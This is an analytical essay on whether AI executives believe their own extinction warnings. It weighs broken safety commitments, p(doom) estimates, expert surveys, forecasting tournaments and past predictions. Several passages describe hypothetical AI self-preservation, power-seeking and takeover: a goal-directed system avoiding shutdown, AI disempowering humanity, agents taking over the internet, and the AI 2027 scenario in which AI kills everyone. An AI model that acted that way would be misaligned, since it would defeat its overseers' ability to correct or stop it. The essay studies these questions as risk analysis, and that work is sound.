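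Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. The amount of money he gave up is not public, but it was probably modest by comparison. He was 75, had sold his start-up to Google a decade earlier for $44 million, and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. But warning that the research that made him famous might prove disastrous went against his pride, and it meant changing his mind late in life, after being unworried for most of his career.

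People who leave AI companies are not typical of those who work there, and those who quit because they find the fears silly seldom make the news. The resignations are strong evidence of what Kokotajlo and Coxon believe, but weaker evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe. Judging by the table, staying is little evidence either way.

Alexander also argues that if companies had invented the warnings, their staff should be much more worried than everyone else. He says independent experts, who never had a stake, are just as concerned, and cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Hinton, who also warns about AI, and Yann LeCun, who does not. LeCun is the one who now runs an AI company, valued at $3 billion.

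The argument works well against the idea that only people with something to sell talk this way. Alexander weakens it slightly by saying that neither Hinton nor Bengio had ties to a major AI company, just after mentioning Hinton's job at Google. It also can't establish what any particular executive thinks. If many disinterested people hold a belief, someone with a stake in it who professes it is more likely to hold it too, so an observer should start with a higher estimate that the executive is sincere than the cynic's one in ten. But a cynical executive could also repeat a warning that honest professors had made respectable.

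### Racing, broken commitments and share sales

A company has no fears of its own, so outsiders can only observe how it behaves when safety becomes expensive. That record is much worse than the founders' early statements gave reason to hope.

In 2017 Wiblin reported that OpenAI was working closely with DeepMind so that nobody would race to deploy systems before showing they were safe. Amodei said that friendships between the two groups helped, and he hoped the arrangement could survive as more competitors arrived. It did not survive, and Amodei became a competitor.

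Specific promises have also given way:

- **OpenAI's computing pledge.** In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power.
- **OpenAI's safeguards.** In April 2025 the company said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.
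- **Anthropic's promise to stop.** The company's policy of 2023 committed it not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place. In early 2025 Amodei could still say that its commitments "have held up pretty well", in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. A new version in February 2026 dropped the unconditional promise, on the ground that stopping alone would not help if competitors pressed on.

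People who didn't believe their own warnings would abandon a promise like Anthropic's as soon as it became inconvenient. Believers might also abandon it if they thought a less careful rival would take the lead, so the change is moderate evidence against belief, not proof of bad faith. It is much stronger evidence that people shouldn't rely heavily on voluntary promises. Coxon, who had no reason to flatter his former employer, told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

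Critics also cite the companies' plans to sell shares to the public, arguing that anyone who expected the end of the world wouldn't bother with a stock market listing. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have such plans, and PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* noted that a victory for Musk could derail OpenAI's. But Amodei doesn't expect the end of the world. He puts the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent, which leaves a 75 percent chance that shares will be worth having. The companies also need enormous sums for computing, whatever their leaders believe. Almost anyone in their position would sell shares, whether or not they believed the warnings, so the plans are little evidence either way.

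Amodei wrote in January that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, it will be good evidence that money was not their motive. It would be weaker evidence about whether they fear AI, because generous people can be wrong about technology or indifferent to its risks.

### Essays and prospectuses

A company that offers shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the material risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false statement or an important omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. An essay on a chief executive's website ordinarily carries no comparable liability. Some people therefore expect the prospectus to reveal what the company really thinks.

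A prospectus could provide better evidence that executives don't believe their warnings than that they do. Lawyers put almost every conceivable misfortune into the list of risks, because a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue over it. A sentence about catastrophe in a prospectus would therefore reveal little more about what executives believe than one in an essay. But if executives said in public that their product might kill everyone, then omitted the possibility from a document that must cover material risks, they would have to explain which statement they stood by.

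The annual reports of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are a partial comparison because they also carry legal liability. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In its reports for 2023 and 2024, Alphabet warned investors that AI could produce harmful content and bring lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation, but it did not list extinction as a risk. Alphabet's lawyers and directors may not share Hassabis's fears. Or they may have left extinction out only because such reports concern losses to shareholders, which companies usually describe in terms of sales and lawsuits.

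OpenAI has been more candid with investors. It told backers of its profit-making arm to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. This resembles what Amodei said to Wiblin in 2017. Such a warning is an odd way to raise funds, although it could also be read as the biggest promise in the document.

Anthropic's draft was still confidential when Coxon resigned, so critics could not compare its list of risks with Amodei's essays.

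### Sincere belief with convenient conclusions

The most likely cases fall between disinterested honesty and deliberate deception. People can come to believe something partly because it suits them, without ever lying. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

It is not obviously convenient for someone who builds AI to believe that it might kill everyone, but it is convenient to believe that the danger makes it important for their own company to be ahead. Coxon told Axios that colleagues sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing on. He was describing people who were afraid, and whose fear of rivals benefited their employer.

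Outsiders who shared the fear were slow to challenge this. *What just happened?*, an essay on the AI safety community, describes people who accepted arguments about how to make AGI go well but were committed, emotionally and strategically, to almost never calling out misuse of those arguments. It also says the community rarely criticized AGI companies until recently. If that is right, company staff could hold a self-serving version of a sincere belief for years with little objection from the people whose opinion they valued.

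Selection has a similar effect without changing anyone's mind. Imagine 1,000 qualified researchers, of whom 200 fear a catastrophe. A company that promises to build AI carefully hires half of the fearful ones and 5 percent of the others. Its staff then includes 100 people who are afraid and 40 who are not, so 71 percent fear a catastrophe, compared with 20 percent of the field. All of them are sincere, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because the company's promise attracted people who were already afraid.

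Selection may explain part of Marks's remark that the more senior Anthropic's employees are, the more they worry, since the founders set up the company because of such worries. It explains less about OpenAI, where Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that his colleagues held a wide range of views on safety, though most were supportive. Selection also can't account for people who grew more afraid after they joined, perhaps because of what they saw.

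People who fear AI can still have a logical reason to build it. Altman gave one in a 2015 email: if we do not build it, worse people will. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless company leads and 15 percent if a careful one does. Someone who believes this and thinks they are careful has a reason to compete, so continued racing is weak evidence that the racers are not afraid.

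The argument's weakness is that entering a race also speeds it up. If a new competitor makes everyone hurry, the risk might rise to 25 percent under careless leadership and 19 percent under careful leadership. If the careful company has an even chance of winning, its entry then raises the overall risk from 20 to 22 percent. These numbers are also invented, but the history shows that the problem is real. The founders of OpenAI and then of Anthropic could each sincerely see themselves as the responsible ones, and together they produced the race that Coxon resigned over.

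Someone who believes the warnings but builds AI for this reason should at least want everyone to slow down together, because a joint slowdown would remove the excuse. Amodei's September request for a joint slowdown fits that prediction better than OpenAI's lobbying against binding rules does.

### Criticism that does not depend on bad faith

Several critics can accept everything above about sincerity and still keep their objections. Karpf claims that Amodei's commercial motives outweigh his fears, so proof that the fears are real cannot refute him. Anthropic's decision to weaken its promise to stop supports his claim, but its decision to withhold Mythos, which cost it sales, is evidence against the claim.

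Serazio's complaint is about the warnings' effect on their audience. If talk of extinction makes a product look powerful, it does so whether or not the speaker believes it, just as a celebrity photographed in shoes he likes can still help sell them.

Seymour objects that the insiders take figures of speech about a model's goals literally. On this view, sincerity makes matters worse. A cynic would know he was exaggerating and could stop when it no longer benefited him, but a frightened engineer will keep repeating the error and persuade listeners who can see that he means it. Whether it is an error depends on the evidence about AI systems, not on how much the people warning about them have sacrificed.

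## What the extinction probabilities rest on

To judge Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent, a reader needs to know what he was estimating and what anyone could base such an estimate on.

### What "more than 10 percent" means

Nobody can check an extinction forecast the way they can check weather forecasts, because humanity can die out only once. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days and about ten turn out wet, the forecasts were good. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief. Someone who puts the chance at exactly 10 percent thinks AI is about as likely to kill everyone by 2036 as they are to draw the only red ball from a bag of ten.

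Even humanity's survival through the decade would hardly test the estimate. Suppose Hubinger puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10 percent and a skeptic puts it at 1 percent. If humanity survives, Hubinger will have given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the skeptic 99 percent. By Bayes' rule, an observer who had trusted the two equally would then favor the skeptic by only 52 to 48.

The time span matters as much as the number. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, a 10 percent risk over ten years means that (1 − *r*)^10 = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05 percent. An American man of about 60 has a similar chance of dying within a year, but here the risk is of everyone dying at once. The same yearly risk gives very different totals over other periods:

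| Period | Total risk at 1.05% a year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% |
| 3 years | 3% |
| 10 years | 10% |
| 25 years | 23% |
| Until 2100 | 54% |

A person who says "10 percent by 2036" and one who says "54 percent by 2100" could therefore be assuming the same yearly risk. An estimate of 10 percent by 2100 implies a yearly risk of about 0.14 percent, roughly a seventh of Hubinger's.

A constant risk is only a convenient assumption. Hubinger called the danger from existing models low, so he presumably expects most of it later in the decade. The risk could then fall if researchers learned to align very capable systems.

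Axios points out that inside an AI lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public hears it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. But Boeing could base its figure on millions of flights and on tests of the parts. Hubinger has no comparable data, so his estimate is less reliable, though still as alarming.

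### Who has given which figure

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research and called the risk "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two of the highest recent figures, one from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and one reported second-hand from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Axios collected the remaining figures in the table.

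| Person | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Human extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | None given | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | AI catastrophe | None given | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
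| Marcus Williams | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Hinton's December 2024 estimate covered about thirty years. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", although it covers a third of that time.

Amodei's number is higher than Hubinger's, but he may not think extinction is more likely, because his number is the chance of things going really badly. A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI would surely count, and everyone might survive it. Amodei could put extinction at 5 percent or at 20 percent without contradicting himself.

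Williams's figure assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of one or the other, and that either would cut the risk to 10 percent, his overall estimate would be 40 percent. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, also gave a conditional warning. Axios quotes him as expecting people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", in which case "most people could die". He gave no number, and losing control is a different event from extinction.

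A similar percentage can refer to a much less severe outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. But the examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. The result is therefore not comparable to Hubinger's, which is about the end of humanity.

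Prominent people who think the risk is close to zero seldom give a number. Yann LeCun calls the danger overstated and manageable, and Gary Marcus calls Hubinger's forecast a fantasy. A list of published estimates therefore overrepresents worried people.

### How someone might arrive at a number

Most of the people in the table have not published a calculation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so in 2021, in a report for Open Philanthropy. He split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

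- People become able to build AI that plans, understands its own situation and outperforms them at important tasks (65 percent).
- They have strong incentives to build it (80 percent).
- Versions that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
- Some of the systems in use seek power and cause enormous damage (65 percent).
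- They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplied together, the six give about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The result depends mainly on the third, fourth and fifth steps, which have the least evidence. A reader who accepts everything known about today's models could put each of those steps at 80 percent, for a total of 25 percent (the same as Amodei's figure), or at 20 percent, for a total of 0.4 percent.

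Some people worried about AI think this method gives totals that are too low. It counts only one route to disaster and leaves out others, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, so they tend to give each later step too low a probability. The method is still useful because two people with different totals can see which step they disagree about.

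### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will match people and what may follow. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest results, which its subtitle summarizes as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers answered in 2024, before the models and accidents of the past two years.

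The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and its results show how much the wording of a question matters. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15 percent took part. The team checked whether some groups had been much more likely to respond than others and mostly found similar rates. That is reassuring, but the views of the other 85 percent are unknown.

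Grace's team put the extinction question in several versions to different respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that there were four, and that the median answer was 5 percent for all but one of them. Three of the versions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause and period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
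| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. But the median estimate for loss of control was 10%, twice the 5% median for AI advances in general. Different people answered each version of the question, so the respondents did not contradict themselves, and because most people answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, the result suggests that their estimates were not very firm, as does the fact that a 100-year limit made no difference to the median.

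The same researchers were no more consistent about dates. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean above the median. If five researchers answered 1, 2, 5, 20 and 53 percent, the median would be 5 and the mean 16.2, just as in the first row. Reporting only the mean would make the typical researcher's estimate seem about three times as high as it was, while reporting only the median would hide that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

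In a preprint of the paper, Grace (2024) reported that 68 percent of these respondents nonetheless thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Respondents also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

Several researchers disliked the questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He complained that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen, or what the AI could do and when. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. Her survey does answer that question, but van Erven's complaint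 counts against using it to estimate how large the risk is.

The choice of respondents can change the result even more than the wording. Kestin and Soares asked attendees at their Harvard event a version of the 2023 question, and the mean answer before the talk was 50.5 percent.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the original question. Their answers should not count as further evidence for Hubinger's figure because, as Kauk warns, they probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published expert surveys.

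### Why only 3 percent worry most about extinction

Critics of the warnings often cite *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a University College London team in which only about 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. *Nature* also mentioned the survey in April 2026. The team emailed nearly 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analyzed 4,260 sets of answers, from about 4 percent of the people invited.

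The team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Malicious use was the most common worry, mentioned in 10.6 percent of answers. The public's poor understanding of the technology (5.4 percent) and hype (5.1 percent) were also mentioned more often than existential risk (3.4 percent). Alignment and control appeared in 4.0 percent of answers, and human disempowerment in 1.0 percent. Together with existential risk, these account for at most 8.4 percent of answers, because the team could file one answer under several headings.

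This is consistent with a median extinction estimate of 5 percent. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI eventually kills everyone, but is almost certain that it is spreading lies now, might well name the lies if asked for a single worry. Similarly, most people wear seat belts even though a fatal car crash isn't their biggest worry. The UCL result reflects what researchers worry about most, so it doesn't show that 97 percent of them deny the danger.

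The surveys also reached different people. Grace's respondents had published at top venues, whereas the UCL survey included social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences. The half of UCL respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to worry most about extinction or alignment (5 percent, compared with 1 percent of the rest).

O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking experts for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty among them. That is true when a headline reports only the median, but the full set of answers ranges from near zero to above 50 percent. A question that allows only one worry also hides differences, because it can't distinguish someone who ranks extinction second from someone who finds it absurd. In the blog post *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member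 of the UCL team, says their survey is valuable for showing current concerns, not for predicting anything.

A third kind of question is about what should happen. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a sign of widespread unease, but it doesn't show anyone's p(doom). A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent might want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks, and another who puts it at 20 percent might oppose one for fear that China would take the lead.

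### Superforecasters and specialists

People who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting the future. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions whose answers are known within a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, including AI experts, and paid them to forecast disasters and try to persuade one another.

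| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI specialists (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The institute then tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The groups were closer on the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a severe decline in human welfare within the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40 percent and the skeptics at 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly the danger would arrive.

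Since then the superforecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. In 2022 they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6 percent. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of about 10 percent, compared with about 25 percent for the specialists.

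The evidence doesn't show that the specialists are also right about extinction. When the institute checked individual forecasters, those who had been more accurate about near-term events were not consistently more or less worried about extinction. But the errors do undermine any low estimate that relied on AI progressing slowly. A superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely because advanced AI was decades away should now raise the estimate, while one who expected people to control the technology when it came has less reason to.

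### Objections to the extinction scenario

Some critics object to the scenario itself and think arguing over percentages concedes too much. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He argues that AI companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand. He thinks this myth leads the public to assume that these men must know best about the danger, and to treat their progress as something like a law of nature.

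Ball is right that building a model does not make anyone an expert on extinction. People who train AI systems learn how those systems fail in tests, but the work teaches them very little about how governments or armies would respond to a hostile one. He also has a point that a single p(doom) can make human decisions look like a law of nature, because it combines a belief about technology with a belief about what people will decide to do. Williams's conditional estimate is better in this respect because it makes clear that the outcome depends on policy.

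The article's subtitle goes further and calls AI catastrophe "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". But Ball's own examples include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's prophecies, and neither man was selling AI. Even if Ball is right that the companies have framed the debate to suit themselves, that doesn't settle how likely people are to lose control of very capable systems.

Richard Seymour instead disputes the mechanism, because he thinks a model's "goals" are only a figure of speech and cannot make it want to survive.

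Defenders reply that the argument does not require an AI to have desires. A chess program has no wish to keep its queen, but it usually protects it because it calculates that losing it would make checkmate less likely. A system that chose its actions by their expected effect on some target could avoid being switched off for the same reason. This reply works for a system that pursues one target consistently across many situations. It is less convincing for a language model that can behave like a very different character from one conversation to the next. However, developers are now training models to complete long tasks by themselves, which rewards them for pursuing a target more consistently, as the chess program does.

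Van Erven's complaint that nobody specifies how extinction would happen is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and others reply that someone playing chess against a much stronger opponent can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. But chess has fixed rules, and the stronger player's past games show their strength. To kill everyone, an AI would need laboratories, factories or weapons, and would have to overcome people trying to stop it and reach scattered communities in places like Greenland. These obstacles lower the probability of extinction more than that of lesser disasters, which fits the lower figures that both superforecasters and specialists gave for extinction. They are less of a barrier to disempowerment, since an AI could take control of the economy without harming remote communities.

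In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which often covers AI. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Opposing guests mainly disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause what. They rarely disagreed about current facts or whether extinction would be bad.

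In an interview, LeCun argues that breakthroughs in AI will spread quickly, so no single actor will get far ahead, and that every technology has prompted countermeasures. He says that if an AI system tries to manipulate people, their own AI assistants will block it, much as a filter blocks spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a century while it modified itself. He adds that a mistake in cybersecurity can be repaired, but one that causes extinction cannot.

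Each argument has a gap. LeCun's countermeasures have worked against threats that left people alive to improve the countermeasures, and his AI assistants protect people only if the assistants are trustworthy. Yampolskiy shows that nobody can guarantee that AI is safe, but nobody can guarantee that nuclear weapons or bridges are safe either. That doesn't mean disaster is likely, because many bugs are harmless and people can catch some of the others in time.

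Some experts may be unworried because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as survival. The experts who knew least about such concepts were the least concerned. Learning the arguments might have made people worry, or people who were already worried might have looked them up.

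### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by calculating its orbit, but nobody has a comparable record or theory for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard the published figures as guesses that look more exact than they are. Relying on good forecasters doesn't solve the problem, because it would take a great many rare events to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 1 in 1,000 from one who wrongly says 1 in 100.

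Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on grounds that reasonable citizens can reject. In their view, reasonable citizens can reject extinction estimates because there is no agreed method for producing them. They prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as better defenses against cyberattacks. In later work they describe AI as a "normal technology", a phrase that O'Donovan and colleagues adopt for their own findings.

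The usual reply is that a government that refuses to use a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a safety rule would delay new medicines and cost a million lives, but would also cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, the rule saves more lives than it costs if the risk is above 0.125 percent, or 1 in 800:

*risk × 0.1 × 8 billion = 1 million*

A government that rejected the rule to get the medicines would be betting that the risk was below 1 in 800. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to this bet too, since no record or theory shows that the risk is that low.

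The reply is sound, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes think. The "tenth" in the example is as much a guess as the risk itself. If the rule drove development to careless companies abroad, it might save nobody. Two officials who both put the risk of extinction at 10 percent could therefore still disagree about the rule. The calculation is most useful in reverse, when officials use it to work out how low the risk would have to be for their decision to make sense.

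People who handle other dangers are used to thinking this way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey that asked American national security professionals, including retired admirals and generals, to compare the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe with the highest chance they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Sixty-one percent put the risk at or above their own limit. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and it asked about catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Still, the result shows that concern about the level of risk extends beyond the AI industry.

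### Too high, too low or unknown

The most widely quoted estimates are probably higher than those of AI researchers in general. Hubinger's estimate for one decade is at least twice the median that Grace's respondents gave for a broader event over a century. Worried people are also more likely to join safety teams, record videos for Palisade and give a number when a reporter asks.

Other evidence suggests that the lower estimates are out of date. The surveys come from 2023 and 2024 and the forecasting tournament from 2022, and progress since then has been much faster than most participants expected. Hubinger and Nanda have also worked with recent models, possibly including unreleased ones. Even together, these considerations don't establish whether an estimate of 10 percent should be 3 percent or 30.

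For Carlsmith's six steps to give a total of 95 percent, they would have to average more than 99 percent each. Yudkowsky avoids this requirement by rejecting the format, since he thinks many things must all go right for humanity to survive. But he then has to show that each of those things is unlikely to go right, and the researchers who work on them disagree. Someone who accepts that very capable AI is coming and that companies will build it would have to put each of the three uncertain steps at about 5 percent to reach a total of 1 in 10,000. Estimates that low require a lot of confidence in methods that Marks, who works on them, says can only "nudge" a model toward better behavior.

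Between those extremes, the evidence is too weak to show whether Hubinger's estimate is too high or too low. His post didn't break the estimate into steps that others could check, and publishing such a breakdown would advance the argument more than offering further percentages.

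## How past warnings compare with what happened

Nobody can check Hubinger's estimate before 2036, but people on both sides have made smaller claims about what AI would do by a certain date, and some of those dates have passed. A good record on these claims would be a reason to listen to someone's views on extinction, though it wouldn't prove them right.

### What counts as a hit or a miss

A prediction can be fairly tested only if it specifies an event and a date. The 2023 statement on extinction gives no date, and neither did LeCun when he called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" that year, so nothing that has happened since could show either of them to be wrong.

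A warning can be right even if the disaster never happens, because precautions may have prevented it. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and very little broke on 1 January. Skeptics who call that a false alarm have to explain what would have happened without the repairs. But people who give warnings can't assume that precautions explain every quiet year, and one way to check is to look at places that took few precautions. Italy prepared much less than the United States and also had few problems, which suggests that people had exaggerated at least part of the danger.

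Many warnings are also about what AI "could" do, and a claim about an ability can be true even if nobody ever uses that ability to cause harm.

### Warnings and dismissals since 2023

Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. The most detailed warning is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, kills everyone.

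On the other side, Marcus predicted in January 2025 that nobody would build artificial general intelligence that year. The same month, LeCun said that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would rely on today's kind of language model. In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged that further development would pose low risk over the next six months if trends held, though it could not rule out a break in those trends.

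| Claim | Due | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI could let many more people carry out biological attacks | July 2026 | No large attack, but developers had added safeguards | Undecided |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | AI was still behind people at many tasks | Wrong |
| Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | AI later wrote most of the code at leading companies, but not everywhere | Too early |
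| *AI 2027*: AI speeds up a leading company's algorithmic progress by half | Early 2026 | Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October, probably mostly because of AI | Roughly right, perhaps early |
| *AI 2027*: length of task that AI can finish | Autumn 2026 | Real tasks inside two companies were about a hundred times shorter | Much too high |
| Amodei: a swarm of agents could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | – | Open |
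| Marcus: no artificial general intelligence in 2025 | End of 2025 | None appeared | Right |
| METR: low risk if trends hold | May 2026 | No catastrophe, though one trend broke in February | Right |
| LeCun: nobody relies on today's language models | 2028 to 2030 | Still the basis of the leading systems | Open |

The warning about biological weapons is hard to judge because people acted on it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make such a weapon. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document of that name, says Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in these protections for eleven months. The gap was in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. If nobody exploited it, the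 safeguards don't fully explain the absence of attacks.

*AI 2027* gets two rows because it did well on one measure and badly on another. The second measure comes from METR, which times human experts on a set of tasks and finds the longest ones that an AI agent completes reliably. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), that length doubled about every seven months for years, and more recently every three to four. However, the tasks must be ones that a computer can mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of task length with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the tasks in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's agents could manage in practice, and 114 times as long as Google's could.

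Naam also converted benchmark scores for the best model on 1 September into a task length of 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's. By his calculation, OpenAI's agents were reliable only on real research tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Critics told Naam that some of those tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies. Both objections would narrow the gap, but they seem unlikely to close one of a hundredfold. METR found a similar problem in a March 2026 study from *Notes*, its list of shorter studies. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed an automatic test.

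None of the prominent warnings in the table predicted a catastrophe by now, so the absence of one doesn't count against them. The warnings whose dates have passed were mostly about AI capability, and they tended to be right about the direction of change but too early in their timing. The dismissals that proved correct looked only a few months or a year ahead.

### The low point of 2025

The second half of 2025 went badly for people who had warned about AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and many users found it a smaller step than they had expected. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. Kokotajlo pushed his own forecast back to around 2030. The worried experts whom Obsolete interviewed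 at the end of the year had not changed their minds about the danger, though their view had become unfashionable.

Sacks said the doomers expected the leading model to improve itself and leave all the others behind, but that several companies' models were performing about equally well and kept overtaking one another. That observation has held up, since OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to trade the lead. But AI could be dangerous even without a runaway leader, because several companies could lose control of similar systems, and competition between them might make that more likely.

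*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 30 November 2025) gave the fullest statement of the skeptical case. El Louadi, who teaches management in Tunis, wrote that the argument for catastrophe requires three things: sustained recursive self-improvement, AI that understands its situation and acts strategically, and deadly misalignment that nobody can correct. He found none of them in the record of 2023 to 2025. He wrote that people had conceived every major advance in AI design, and that models set to improve themselves improved slightly for one or two rounds and then stalled.

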